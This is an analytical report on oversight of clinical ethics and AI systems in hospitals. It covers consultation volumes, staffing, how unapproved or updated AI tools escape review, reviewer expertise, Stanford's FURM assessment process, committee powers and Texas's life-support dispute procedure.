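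A better check is to look for cases that nobody has referred. *Do we understand the intervention?* describes a hospital model in which an ethicist reviews the case of every patient who reaches a fifth day in intensive care, whether or not anyone has asked. Suppose the ethicist reviews 40 such patients and finds serious conflicts in ten cases, only one of which staff had reported. The hospital can then estimate that staff refer 10 percent of serious conflicts, which it could not have learned from referred cases alone.

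Just asking staff is less reliable. In *Two Approaches of 'Proactive Consultation'*, an ethics team describes its monthly visits to wards, intensive care units and operating theatres. At first, staff often answered "nothing in particular". Nurses in each department now gather cases for the team, without having to decide first whether a problem counts as ethical.

### Staffing and "supply-sensitive care"

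Fox and Duke used multiple linear regression to find out which features of a hospital go with a high caseload. The method estimates how the number of consultations differs between hospitals that differ in one feature and match in the others. Size, teaching status and urban location affected volume through three measures of staffing: the number of full-time staff in the ethics programme, which mattered most, the share of consultations that one person handled alone, and whether the informant's main role included the word "ethics". If large hospitals had more consultations simply because they had more patients, size would have remained a strong predictor among hospitals with the same ethics staff.

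They concluded that ethics consultation is "supply-sensitive care", a term from research on why some American regions use far more medical care than others. *Supply-Sensitive Care*, a 2007 brief from the Dartmouth Atlas Project, defines it as care whose frequency is not determined by medical theory or scientific evidence. Across 306 regions, differences in hospital bed supply accounted for 54 percent of the variation in admissions for non-surgical conditions, but only 6 percent for hip fractures. Nearly everyone with a broken hip goes to hospital, but doctors have no agreed rule for when to admit a patient with heart failure, so they admit more of these patients where there are empty beds.

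An ethics consultation is closer to the heart failure case, because no guideline specifies when to request one. AI risks probably include both kinds. If an infusion pump's software gives a patient ten times the right dose, someone will report it however few reviewers the hospital has. But an algorithm that ranks one group of patients slightly too low on a waiting list may be noticed only where a reviewer has time to ask around.

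The survey recorded staffing and caseload at the same time, so services may have hired more staff because they were already busy. Nash, an ethics director quoted in *Ethics services report unprecedented surge in demand for consultations*, says that a volunteer group "is not going to work" at 300 or more consultations a year, and that daily requests drive volunteers away. Executives who care about ethics may also increase both staffing and caseload by funding posts and urging staff to request consultations. Very few hospitals have any full-time ethics staff, so a handful of exceptionally busy services could have strongly influenced the regression.

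Changes within one hospital are more informative, because its size and type stay roughly the same. At North York General Hospital in Toronto, according to Relias Media's *Data Tell the Story of Ethics’ Increasing Workload*, a full-time ethicist handled 131 consultations in 2017. The hospital then halved the post. Consultations declined for two years and later recovered to 102, which is 78 percent of the old caseload on 50 percent of the paid time. So staffing seems to matter, but volume did not simply follow it. (The recovery did not win back the other half of the post.)

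Outreach may matter as much as staff posts in bringing cases to reviewers. Ethics consultations at Houston Methodist Hospital rose from 120 in 2011 to 450 in 2013, and at Baylor St. Luke's Medical Center from about 20 in 2017 to 150 a year. Joseph Sayegh, who administers the centre that serves both, attributes the increases to education campaigns in which ethicists attended unit meetings, joined ward rounds and handed out information. He has an interest in crediting his own campaigns, but it is hard to explain such steep increases by sicker patients. The ethicists needed paid hours for this work, so one way staffing could increase referrals is by giving ethicists time for outreach.

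Other evidence also links paid or trained ethics staff to more consultations. *Many ethics services need better information on volume* reports a review of 19 studies in which services with a single ethicist had higher volumes than committees or small teams, although the sample was small and the hospitals were mostly alike. One of the reviewers says that hospitals usually see a large spike when they fund such a post. In *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams*, 40.8 percent of hospices with a trained ethics consultant held six or more consultations a year, compared with 23.1 percent of those without one. The difference was much smaller for outpatient teams, at 33.9 percent compared with 28.8 percent. *Growing an ethics consultation service*, by Gorka, Craig and Spielman, follows one service whose requests grew from 19 in 1990 to 551 in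 2013. Growth on that scale would both require more staff and result from having them, so causation very likely runs in both directions. Nobody can yet say how many extra cases a new post brings in.

More consultations do not necessarily avert more harm. The Dartmouth Atlas Project reports that patients in regions where care was more intensive had higher death rates and were no more satisfied, and Fox and Duke do not settle how many consultations are right. The benefit of more consultations depends largely on which cases staff hold back. If they refer the worst cases first, the hundredth consultation of the year will matter less than the tenth. But if nurses keep quiet mainly when a powerful doctor is involved, as some in San Diego seem to, the cases they don't refer may include the worst.

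### How AI systems escape review

AI systems can escape review in more ways than a dispute on a ward can. For example, staff may use tools that their employer has never approved. HealthLeaders' *Physician AI Adoption Surges* (2026) reports an American Medical Association survey in which 81 percent of physicians used AI in their practice, more than double the share in 2023. They reported an average of 2.3 uses, up from 1.1. The most common were documentation help and summaries of medical research. A hospital normally has to buy and install documentation software, but a doctor can summarise research with a free chatbot on a phone.

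HealthLeaders does not report how much of this use the doctors' employers had approved, so the survey does not measure how much AI escapes review, but it does give an idea of the scale. At 2.3 uses per doctor, a hospital with 500 doctors would have 1,150 combinations of a doctor and a task. Many will involve the same few products, but a committee that has reviewed ten products should check whether those ten cover most of the 1,150.

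Vendors also add AI features to software that a hospital already has. Nobody at the hospital proposes the feature, so there is no project team to fill in an intake form. Finally, a system can change after approval. The vendor may replace the underlying model and keep the product's name, or staff may start using a tool for patients whom the reviewers never considered. The approval stays on file even though the system is no longer as the committee examined it.

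### Four ways to find them

Under voluntary referral, the model used in hospital ethics, anyone with a concern can bring it to the committee. This costs little and can pick up problems that appear only in daily use. But people may not refer a case because, as in the San Diego survey, they do not know whom to call or they expect a senior colleague to object. With AI, they also may not know that a product contains it. Many doctors would probably answer if someone asked, since 85 percent of those in the American Medical Association survey expected to be consulted about or directly involved in decisions to adopt AI. They will be less forthcoming if the hospital disciplines those who admit to using an unapproved tool.

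Under mandatory intake, teams must submit every AI system before use. Some organisations go further and assess every proposal, as Stanford's health system does. Like the five-day trigger in intensive care, mandatory intake doesn't depend on anyone being worried. But it does depend on people knowing that they are introducing an AI system, and someone has to enforce it. An IT department that refuses to install unregistered software can do this better than a committee that meets monthly. Mandatory intake also sends reviewers many harmless systems, so they need a quick way to sort them, such as risk tiers.

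A purchasing check requires buyers to ask whether a product uses AI before they sign a contract. Vendors are most willing to cooperate at that point, and buyers can insist on a clause requiring notice of new AI features and changed models. But free tools never reach the purchasing office, and with a five-year contract the office may have only one chance to ask.

An inventory is a list of the AI systems in use, ideally with each one's purpose, version, responsible person and date of last review. The people compiling it can use contracts, network records and staff surveys. Unlike the other three methods, an inventory can reveal systems that nobody reported or bought.

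The table below sets out what each method should reveal. The entries follow from how the methods work and are not measured detection rates.

| What happens | Voluntary referral | Mandatory intake | Purchasing check | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital buys a new AI product | If the buyer thinks of it | Yes, if the buyer follows the rule | Yes | Yes, but perhaps after use begins |
| A doctor uses a free chatbot | If the doctor volunteers it | If the doctor knows the rule applies | No | If compilers use network records or ask staff |
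| A vendor adds AI to approved software | If a user notices and objects | If the rule covers updates | At renewal, or earlier with a notice clause | If compilers check features as well as product names |
| A vendor replaces an approved model | If users see worse results | If the rule covers changes | Only with a notice clause | If compilers record and recheck versions |

An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as someone finishes it. If a new AI features appear each year at a steady rate, and someone updates the inventory every T years, the average number in use but missing from the list is:

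average missing = a × T / 2

With 24 new features a year and an annual update, the number missing climbs from 0 to 24 between updates and averages 12. Quarterly updates cut the average to 3 but mean doing the work four times as often. These figures assume, optimistically, that each update finds every missing feature.

A hospital can roughly estimate how many AI tools it has missed by comparing two separate searches. Suppose network records reveal 40 tools and a staff survey reveals 30, with 20 on both lists. The survey found half of the tools on the network list. If it found half of all the tools in the hospital, there are 60. The two lists together contain 50, which leaves about 10 that neither search found. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The estimate assumes the searches are independent, but they probably are not, since a doctor who uses a chatbot on a personal phone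 to avoid the network may also leave it out of the survey. The number missed is therefore probably higher than 10.

### A feature that arrives with an update

Suppose a hospital bought its patient messaging software two years ago on a five-year contract. The software had no AI, so the AI committee never reviewed it. The vendor then releases a routine update with a feature, on by default, that drafts replies to patients' questions. Nurses check each draft before sending it, but they are busy. One draft tells a patient to keep taking a medicine that a doctor stopped last week.

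A nurse who spots the mistake will probably correct it and move on, or report a fault to the IT helpdesk. Voluntary referral works only if she or someone at the helpdesk recognises this as a matter for the AI committee. The mandatory intake rule covers "new AI systems", and nobody in the hospital thinks of the update as one. The purchasing office has nothing to check for another three years, because the update came free under the existing contract. Whoever next revises the inventory, on 1 January, might find the feature if they check what the messaging software now does. By then the software will have written about 24,000 drafts, at 200 a day.

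The IT staff who install a software update have an early chance to catch any AI feature it contains. Hospitals commonly test updates to important software before release, and the testers could also check whether the new version adds or changes anything that writes, ranks, predicts or recommends. If it does, they would leave the feature off and send it to intake. This amounts to mandatory intake with a wider definition of "new", carried out by staff who already handle every update. A clause in the original contract requiring the vendor to give notice of such changes would have alerted the hospital even earlier.

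The extra question can also miss features, because it depends on release notes that may describe the feature as "faster replies" and on an analyst having time to try it out. When the software runs on the vendor's servers, the feature may appear without the hospital installing anything. The notice clause is then the only one of these safeguards that could reveal the feature before the first patient gets a reply.

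## The expertise and time needed to review one AI system

To review an AI system, someone on the review body must understand it well enough to see what could go wrong. That takes expertise and hours of work, but a committee that meets once a month may have only minutes for each system.

### Training and practice in hospital ethics

Most people who do ethics consultations in American hospitals have no advanced qualification in the subject. In the national survey by Fox and colleagues, 8.0 percent had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. A further 40.3 percent had learned under the formal supervision of an experienced colleague, and 41.3 percent had learned on their own. In 2000, the shares were 5, 41 and 45 percent, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

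Experience can make up for missing qualifications, but most of these people get little of it. The survey's national totals are 68,000 consultations a year and 27,000 people to do them, an average of only 2.5 each, even after doubling since 2000.

The figure of 2.5 cases per person per year counts each case once, but people share cases. Services averaged 4.6 people per case, so the average person may have taken part in nearly 12 cases a year (2.5 × 4.6) while doing less than a quarter of the work on each. That is probably still too high for most people, because large hospitals have most of the cases and consultants working alone handle close to half of those. The medians were three cases a year per service, seven people per service who did consultations and four people per case. Combining these medians gives a rough estimate of about 1.7 cases per person per year (3 × 4 / 7), or eight or nine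 over five years.

People with bioethics qualifications mostly work in large hospitals, which also handle most of the cases. Hospitals with 500 or more beds averaged 1.6 people with a fellowship or degree in bioethics, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 in hospitals with fewer than 300 beds. Reviewers in small hospitals therefore tend to lack both training and practice.

### Standards and certification

The 2000 survey alarmed bioethicists, and partly in response they spent the next two decades writing standards. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the field's professional association, already had competency guidelines from 1998, which it revised in 2011, according to Relias Media's *Guidelines offer models for improving quality*. The third edition, ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultation*, sets out the skills, knowledge and personal attributes a consultant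 needs, with quality indicators that a service can use to assess itself. It is meant for small committees and individual practitioners as well as large departments. The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Catholic Health Association wrote their own standards, and ASBH added a code of ethics, a case-based study guide and finally an examination.

Since 2018, consultants who pass that examination have been able to call themselves Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C). ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C) Examination Candidate Handbook* (2020) required a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of clinical ethics experience in the previous four years. Candidates did not need a degree in bioethics, so in principle a nurse who had taught herself the work could qualify.

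The hours requirement is harder to meet, because 400 hours in four years is nearly two hours a week and most people in ethics programmes give less than one. Someone who gives half an hour a week accumulates 104 hours in four years, and the total then stops growing because hours more than four years old no longer count.

By June 2023 only 779 people had earned the certificate, according to Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program*. In *One Letter Apart*, Ellen Fox, who led the national survey, reports counting 1,010 holders in the public directory in August 2026. That is under 4 percent of the estimated 27,000 consultants nationwide, although the directory may omit some holders. Ethics consultants have no licensing board, so each hospital decides what qualifications to ask for.

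Fox also warns about a credential with a nearly identical name, the HCEC-C, which a private company awards for completing its own courses and open-book tests. Fox holds the HEC-C and so has a stake in the comparison, but Fox's criteria are sensible for judging any AI course a committee member might take. They include whether an independent body accredits the certificate, whether the examination is separate from the course, and whether candidates must show practical experience.

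It is hard to tell whether any of this has improved consultations. The national survey finished in 2018, the year certification began, so it could not have measured the effect of the examination. But the competency guidelines were already twenty years old by then, and the share of people with formal training had barely changed. Fox and colleagues suspect that the reforms mostly reached large teaching hospitals. An AI review body that adopts a competency standard should expect a similar result unless it also gives members the time to meet that standard.

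### Research ethics committees and AI

Research ethics committees have already had to judge AI projects with their existing members. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, published in June 2026, describes how this has gone in Tanzania. Between October 2023 and June 2024, the researchers interviewed 15 committee members and 10 heads of committee secretariats from 10 committees across the mainland. They held each interview in Swahili or English for 30 to 60 minutes, then grouped the responses by theme.

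The committees lacked technical expertise more than general experience. Two-thirds of the members had served for more than five years, and 80 percent of all participants had postgraduate degrees. But only one of the 15 members was an information technologist; the others included doctors, lawyers, pharmacists and a vet. The head of one secretariat said that staff could check that forms were complete, but that "evaluating algorithmic fairness or bias is beyond our capacity". The committees' written procedures covered research in general and did not mention AI, so members had to improvise.

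Committees often turned to outside experts, but staff needed time to find them and had to fit the review around their schedules. One secretariat head described backlogs when no experts were available. Lack of money caused further delays, because members receive a stipend for attending meetings and a committee without funds cannot meet regularly. One member said that some protocols (the detailed plans that researchers submit) waited two or three months for review.

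The researchers chose some participants for convenience, and 25 interviews cannot show how often a committee approved a flawed AI study. Rich hospitals also need not worry about stipends, but the lack of technical knowledge is more likely to be widespread. The researchers cite similar dependence on outside experts in Kenya and Uganda, and American boards had the same difficulty with an earlier technology. Yessian (1999), in *Institutional Review Boards*, told Congress that many IRBs lacked the scientific expertise to assess new techniques such as genetic testing. Yessian's office at the Department of Health and Human Services had collected data from about 75 boards, whose members were mostly volunteers, and concluded that the boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise".

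A project team's answers can also sound better than they are. Anna Wexler of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues examined what applicants to a grant programme on AI and ageing wrote about ethics. *Growing Demand for Ethics Expertise to Evaluate AI Tools Before Use* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports that the applicants relied mostly on anonymising data to protect privacy, although linking the data to another data set can often re-identify people. Two-thirds promised extra protection for people who could not give valid consent, but few explained how they would assess people's ability to consent.

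A hurried committee might well have passed both answers. A reviewer needs some technical knowledge to see the weakness in the first, but mainly needs time to see the weakness in the second, since a careful reader of any background could notice that the explanation is missing.

### Where the expertise can come from

Adding a data scientist to the committee is an inexpensive way to have technical expertise available for every case, but one specialist cannot cover everything. Lidz, who has studied recordings of IRB meetings, points out in *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule* that a cardiologist probably does not know enough to judge the risks of a kidney study. Similarly, someone who builds models to predict hospital admissions may know little about image analysis or chatbots.

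If a committee of 15 has only one data scientist, that person can also easily end up reviewing every technical question alone. Yessian reported that many overloaded boards relied on one pre-assigned reviewer to read and summarise each study, and that on some boards the other members said little unless an assigned reviewer raised a concern. In a small organisation, the data scientist may also have helped choose the system, which leaves nobody independent to check it.

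Outside advisers can bring the right speciality to each case, but they can cause delays, as the Tanzanian committees described, and they do not know the hospital. Someone inside has to know enough to ask them the right question. In 2001, the National Cancer Institute organised this kind of outside help for American IRBs by setting up a central board to review large cancer trials on behalf of local boards. Its 16 members came from across the country and included cancer specialists, ethicists and patient advocates. Each received $200 for every meeting they attended.

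According to *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (Christian, Goldberg and colleagues, 2002), the central board took only two or three new protocols a month, which left time to discuss each in depth. It could also question the study's leader, whereas local boards usually had to rely on a local investigator who might have had little to do with the design. Of its first 20 protocols, the central board approved 17 with modifications and 2 after substantial revision, and had not yet finished with the last.

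Most of the authors worked at the institute that ran the board, so their praise for its discussions deserves some caution. The local boards also had reservations. They could accept the central review after a quick check, but by March 2002 they had done so 15 times and had chosen to do their own full review 25 times, so the central review saved them less work than it could have.

Training existing members avoids this problem because the expertise stays in the committee. Michael Zimmer, who directs a data ethics centre at Marquette University, tells Kusterbeck that ethicists do not need to become computer scientists, but should be able to talk about machine learning, data governance and how algorithms produce decisions. That seems realistic for a part-time member. That knowledge would help with the anonymisation example, but probably not with checking a vendor's statistics.

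Training also takes time away from committee work. If a member normally gives the committee half an hour a week, a 16-hour course takes as much time as 32 weeks of that work. This may be why so many boards provide little training. According to Yessian, new IRB members in the 1990s rarely got much more than a stack of reading, and learned the rest on the job.

The remaining option is a paid staff team that investigates each system and reports to the committee. The committee can then consist mainly of people who know the wards and the patients, because its members judge the report instead of investigating the system themselves. The cancer institute's central board worked like this, with an administrator and five full-time staff supporting its volunteers. The board had about two posts for each new protocol it handled per month, although the staff also dealt with amendments, annual reviews and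 reports of patients harmed during trials.

Staff numbers and training seem to affect speed. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* followed 807 protocols through 15 boards. Administrative review took longer at boards with more protocols per staff post, and less time at boards where more of the staff were certified. These results concern how fast the boards worked, not what problems they caught.

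With a staff team, the members see only what the staff noticed, so a lay committee is unlikely to find a problem that the report leaves out. It helps to let members question the project team directly and to have someone outside the staff read the draft. A staff team is still probably the best of the four arrangements for a volunteer body, because the long hours fall to paid employees.

### One review at Stanford

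Every AI system proposed for use at Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system, must go through a Fair, Useful and Reliable Model (FURM) assessment, which Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) describe in *Standing on FURM ground*. A member of the data science team coordinates the assessment, and each part has a named lead who knows the subject, such as a clinician, a data scientist, a financial analyst or an ethicist. The people proposing the system first attend a session on what to expect, and then an intake interview.

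Stage 1 assesses whether the system is worth having. One of the first six proposals was a model to find patients with peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, and refer them to a specialist clinic. The team begins by drawing a diagram of the work around a model, marking each point where its output would lead someone to act. It then simulates that work on a computer, including how many patients the staff can handle, because a model that correctly flags fifty people a week does little good if the clinic can see only ten. Stage 1 also includes a comparison of the costs with those of carrying on as before, and an ethics review takes place alongside it.

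Stage 2 covers how to run the system. The assessors work out how to test the model on the hospital's past records and connect it to the hospital's computers. They also identify who will be responsible for its daily use, budget and software.

In stage 3, the team plans the checks on live patients. These begin with a "silent" deployment, in which the model runs but staff don't see its output, so the team can check whether it behaves as it did on old records. Staff then act on the output while the team measures patient outcomes. The team also decides in advance how often to check performance afterwards and when to update or retire the model.

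A small group called the Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for AI (HEAL-AI) carries out the ethics review. According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, after the intake interview the group interviews 8 to 10 people, drawn from the tool's proposers, its prospective users and patients. It also holds a focus group with a standing panel of patients it has trained in the basics of AI. It looks particularly for points where these groups disagree. The patient panel and a panel of AI ethics experts then read the draft report before it goes to the executive committee for a decision.

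The HEAL-AI lab aims to complete a review in 30 days. It says its team has no great technical mastery of machine learning, and it relies on the hospital's data scientists to explain the tools. That is encouraging for hospitals with no machine learning specialist on their ethics staff, though they would still need someone who can explain the tools. The lab also gives away templates and sample reports, according to HEAL-AI's *Resources*, including ones on an AI scribe that summarises clinic visits and on software that drafts appeals against insurers' refusals to pay.

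Two of the first six systems had moved into planning and implementation by the time Callahan and colleagues wrote. These were the arterial disease model and a tool for improving inpatient records and billing codes. Cost accounts for much of the low pass rate, so the rate doesn't show how well the process catches risks. A model to spot heart attacks in the emergency department would have affected only about 150 patients a year. Another, meant to keep cancer patients from needing emergency care, would have required full-time nurses for a fairly small group. Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) reports that Stanford still uses the method but doesn't give a newer count.

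The team had enough staff to complete one stage of one assessment a month. To work out how many it would have in progress at once, it used Little's law, a standard result about queues:

average number in progress = number completed per month × months each one takes

The team reported having two assessments in progress. At a rate of one completed a month, each assessment takes about two months. A system that needs all three stages uses three of the year's twelve assessments, so the team could take at most four systems a year through the whole process. That is in line with its goal of three to five deployments.

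Not every system needs a full review. Stanford wanted to try GPT-4 for drafting replies to patients' messages, much like the software-update feature in the earlier example. The team did only the ethics part of the review so that a pilot could start.

Callahan and colleagues do not say how many working hours an assessment takes or what it costs. They cite an estimate of over $200,000 for integrating a single model into a hospital's work, but that is the cost of the project, not the review. For a rough estimate of the hours the ethics part takes, suppose each interview takes one hour to hold and three more to arrange, transcribe and analyse. Nine interviews then take 36 hours, not counting the focus group or the report. A committee of 15 people who each give half an hour a week would need almost five weeks to supply those hours, even if it did nothing else.

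An ordinary research ethics review takes much less time. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees and characteristics of biomedical research* estimated that each new file took 6 hours of expert time and 4.5 hours of administration, not counting committee meetings. Members and staff of one committee in Lyon estimated how long each task took, checked the times on site and then submitted them to a national panel. Four of the six expert hours were spent assessing the project and writing the report. Even at this rate, a volunteer who gives half an hour a week would take 12 weeks to do the expert work on one file.

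Stanford has advantages that most hospitals lack, including its own data scientists and a bioethics faculty. Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* quotes the lab's directors and two panel members as saying that patients have given useful advice without slowing the assessments. That is plausible, but most of the people describing the process also run it, and they were judging it after one year. A fairer test would be to have a quicker committee review the same systems separately, then compare the two groups' findings.

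### What ten minutes can reveal

If a volunteer committee meets for an hour a month and has six systems on its agenda, it can spend an average of at most ten minutes on each.

IRBs have often worked at this pace or faster. Christian and colleagues cite a 1998 report for the National Institutes of Health that found boards with few protocols discussed each new one for 21 minutes on average, while busy boards gave each one 3 minutes. Seachrist describes a federal report on one board that dealt with 18 new protocols, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 reports of adverse events in a two-and-a-half-hour meeting. That averages less than two minutes for each of the 91 items. Even if the members had ignored everything except the new protocols, they would have had about eight minutes for each.

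Committees elsewhere differ widely in how many protocols they review per meeting. In *Identifying structures, processes, resources and needs of research ethics committees in Egypt*, meetings averaged two hours and 3.8 protocols, or about half an hour per protocol. The South African committees in *Health Research Ethics Committees in South Africa 12 years into democracy* averaged 12 protocols per meeting, and one handled 30. A Thai committee's meetings averaged three hours, according to *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*. If the South African meetings were that long, committees would have 15 minutes per protocol when reviewing 12 and 6 minutes when reviewing 30.

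Three minutes of discussion may be enough to approve a file if someone has already spent six hours on it and found nothing wrong. A short discussion is a problem when nobody examines the file closely outside the meeting.

Recordings of IRB meetings suggest that boards often miss problems in applications. In *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz's team examined 104 applications and judged that only 13 adequately compared the study's risks with its benefits, a comparison that IRBs are meant to check. The boards did not discuss the comparison for 52 of the other 91. Of the 104 applications, 82 also gave too little information about how the study would reduce risk. Lidz thinks boards often assume that research is beneficial, so more time might not have fixed this. A written list of questions might help more.

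Stanford's first assessments give some idea of what a short review of an AI system would miss. The table lists one concern from each of five proposals. The last column is an inference from the kind of knowledge each concern requires, because no committee limited to ten minutes per review assessed these systems.

| Proposed system | Concern in Stanford's assessment | Would it come up in ten minutes? |
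|---|---|---|
| Detecting sepsis that patients develop in hospital | Nobody had tested the model in a clinical setting | Yes, if a member asks where it has been tested |
| Estimating calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | It was unclear who would act on the scores | Yes, if a member asks who receives them |
| Improving records and billing codes | Patients' own bills could rise | Probably, if a member knows about billing |
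| Helping cancer patients avoid emergency visits | The model learned from people who had come to the emergency department, so it may favour those who readily seek care | Only if a member understands how training data can bias a model |
| Screening for arterial disease | It aimed to find missed cases among patients who are not white or not male, but most of those screened would be white | No, unless someone has already analysed the hospital's records |

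A committee can notice in ten minutes that a proposal is missing something, such as a test on real patients or a person responsible for the results. It can ask about these from a list, and an ordinary nurse or manager can tell when the answer is no. The committee needs no technical knowledge to then send the proposal back.

Ten minutes is too short to find a problem that appears only in the data. If a vendor reports that a model is 90 percent accurate, the members cannot tell from a slide whether it is much less accurate for older patients, or whether the vendor tested it at a hospital like theirs. Someone has to analyse the local records before the meeting.

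Reviewers who read only the documents also cannot see how people will use the system. In Fox and colleagues' survey of hospital ethics services, 93.2 percent of active services often or always examined the patient's record, but only 63.1 percent often or always observed the patient directly. Some cases may not need a visit. For an AI system that drafts messages, the equivalent of observing the patient is watching a nurse use the system during a busy shift, which could show that she approves the drafts without reading them.

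The short meeting also saves less time than it seems to. When 15 members spend ten minutes on a system, they use two and a half hours of working time in total, most of it hearing the same summary. With half an hour more, one competent person could have spent three hours reading the evidence.

A committee that cannot get more hours could spend most of its meeting on the system that raises the most concern. In a one-hour meeting covering six systems, spending two minutes on each of the five routine ones would leave 50 minutes for the sixth. Someone would have to read the material on all six beforehand to identify which system needs the extra time.

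## Advice, conditions and the power to stop a deployment

When a review body finds a serious problem, whether anyone fixes it depends partly on the body's formal powers. The table lists these powers roughly from weakest to strongest, along with how each is likely to fail when members lack the time to use it.

| Power | What the body can do | Likely failure without enough hours |
|---|---|---|
| See documents | Obtain the vendor's tests, the contract and incident reports | Nobody reads them |
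| Advise | Recommend for or against a system, or suggest changes | The advice arrives after launch |
| Require a written reply | Make the project team explain why it rejected the advice | Nobody follows up a weak explanation |
| Set conditions | Allow use only if, say, a nurse checks every output | Nobody checks that the nurse does |
| Delay | Hold a system until the team has tested it | Good systems wait along with bad ones |
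| Refuse | Forbid a proposed use | Members approve systems they have not studied |
| Withdraw | Stop a system already in use | Nobody notices that it has gone wrong |

A committee can hold a strong power without the weaker ones. For example, it might be able to refuse a product but have no right to see the vendor's test results, so it would often have to decide without the evidence it needs.

Different people can also hold different powers. A committee that meets monthly can refuse a new system, but if a drug-dosing tool starts giving wrong doses on a Saturday night, someone on duty has to be able to switch it off.

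### Hospital ethics committees mostly advise

The American Medical Association holds that ethics committees should advise and educate, and that nobody should have to accept their recommendations. It adds that doctors and others who reject a recommendation should explain why. Committees cannot enforce this professional guidance, so most can give advice and reasonably expect an explanation when it is rejected.

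The advice often leaves the choice open. In the national survey, Fox and colleagues found that services recommended a single best course of action in 46.3 percent of cases, described a range of acceptable actions in 49.6 percent, and made no recommendation in 4.1 percent. A range still rules out some actions, so if the consultant lists two acceptable plans and the doctor prefers a third, the doctor has to explain why. Some services (14.6 percent) never named a single best course, while 7.7 percent always did.

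Services recorded 80.7 percent of consultations in the patient's medical record, up from 72 percent in 2000. Hospitals with fewer than 100 beds left 35.7 percent out of the record. A recommendation in the record is harder to ignore because the next doctor, or a lawyer, can read it. An AI committee that keeps its advice only in its own minutes makes that advice easier to ignore.

Most ethics programmes have a route to senior management. Danis and colleagues asked which executive oversaw ethics. It was the chief executive in 28.4 percent of hospitals, the chief medical officer in 23.8 percent, the chief nursing officer in 18.7 percent, the chief operating officer in 4.7 percent and someone else in the rest. The survey described this person as someone who would receive periodic reports and might intervene if the programme had big problems. This role gives the executive authority over the programme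 without giving the programme any authority in return.

In 80.5 percent of hospitals, the programme also included an ethics representative among the top executives. This was more common in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds (92.9 percent) than in those with 500 or more (63.1 percent). The small-hospital figure may rest on very few answers, as it matches 13 out of 14, but it is plausible because the chief nurse in a small hospital may well also run the ethics committee. Large hospitals more often had ethics representatives on other committees (60.7 percent, compared with 21.4 percent of small hospitals). For AI review, a seat on the committee that approves purchases may be more useful than a sympathetic executive, since committee members hear about a product before the hospital agrees to buy it.

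Advice can change what doctors do. *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review of reported outcomes, describes a study in which consultations changed the patient's management in at least half of cases about whether an adult was competent to refuse treatment or who should decide for an adult who wasn't competent. Few consultations changed the use of laboratory tests or limb restraints for dying patients. Doctors probably follow advice most readily when they are unsure and have asked for help. One informant in the national survey wished that doctors would take recommendations seriously when they went against the doctors' own inclinations. An AI project team has usually picked its product before the review begins, so an advisory AI committee should expect more cases in which its advice goes against what the team wants to do.

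### IRBs can refuse

An IRB has nearly every power in the table. Under US federal regulations, it can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and it can suspend or end approved research that causes unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a study the IRB has approved but may not approve one it has rejected.

IRBs can change research substantially without refusing anything, so counting refusals understates their effect. The National Cancer Institute's central board required changes to all of the first 19 protocols it finished reviewing, but rejected none. The researchers presumably accepted the changes partly because they could not start without approval.

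### The Texas procedure

Texas gives hospital committees a formal role when a doctor believes that continuing life support is medically inappropriate but the family wants to go on. The patient in these disputes cannot communicate or make decisions. The Texas Advance Directives Act has set out a process for settling them since 1999, and the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3162* (2023) revised that process.

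Under the current law, an ethics or medical committee must review the doctor's refusal, and the doctor may not serve on the committee for that case. The hospital gives the family at least seven days' written notice and continues treatment in the meantime. Relatives may attend with up to four other people, including a lawyer or another doctor, and may present their case. The committee then deliberates without the family or the clinicians treating the patient, and gives the family a written decision with reasons.

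If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital must try to find another doctor or hospital willing to continue treatment. The family has 25 days, and a court can extend this period if it finds a reasonable expectation that a willing provider will turn up. After that, the hospital no longer has to provide life support, although it must usually continue tube feeding.

The House Research Organization's *Amending provisions related to life-sustaining care and DNR orders* (2023) gives the earlier limits as 48 hours' notice and a 10-day wait. Unless the family agrees to an earlier meeting, the shortest time from notice to the end of the obligation therefore rose from about 12 days to 32. It can be longer if another hospital would be more likely to accept the patient after a tracheostomy or the placement of a feeding tube, because the doctors may have to operate first and the 25 days start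 afterwards.

The amendments also restrict the grounds for the committee's decision. It must consider the patient's well-being but may not judge the patient's quality of life. It may consider an existing disability only if the disability is relevant to whether the treatment is medically appropriate. The questions it must consider include whether the treatment would cause severe pain that outweighs its benefit, whether it fits the prevailing standard of care, and whether it goes against the patient's documented wishes.

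The committee cannot order a doctor to stop treatment, but a doctor who follows the whole procedure is immune from lawsuits, prosecution and professional discipline. Texas Alliance for Life, an anti-abortion group that defends the law, points out that the committee can grant or veto this protection. The court in the Quinlan case also tied immunity to a committee's agreement, but in that case the family wanted to withdraw the ventilator, whereas the Texas law protects doctors who stop treatment against the family's wishes.

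According to Pope's 2016 law review article *Procedural Due Process and Intramural Hospital Dispute Resolution Mechanisms*, the procedure was also optional before the amendments. A doctor could skip it and refuse treatment after allowing a reasonable opportunity for a transfer, but then had to rely on having met the professional standard of care, which is hard to establish in intensive care.

### What happened in the Texas cases

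Until 2023 the law did not require hospitals to report cases, so the data come from scattered surveys and hospitals' own accounts, which Pope collects.

| Hospitals and period | Cases | Patient died during the wait | Transferred | Hospital stopped treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hospitals surveyed, 1999–2004 | 256 | 78 | 30 | 33 |
| 16 large hospitals, two to five years each | 65 | 22 | Not given | 27 |
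| Memorial Hermann, 2000–2013 | 34 | 7 | 4 | 15 |
| 202 hospitals surveyed, 2007–2012 | 30 | 10 | 6 | At most 10 |

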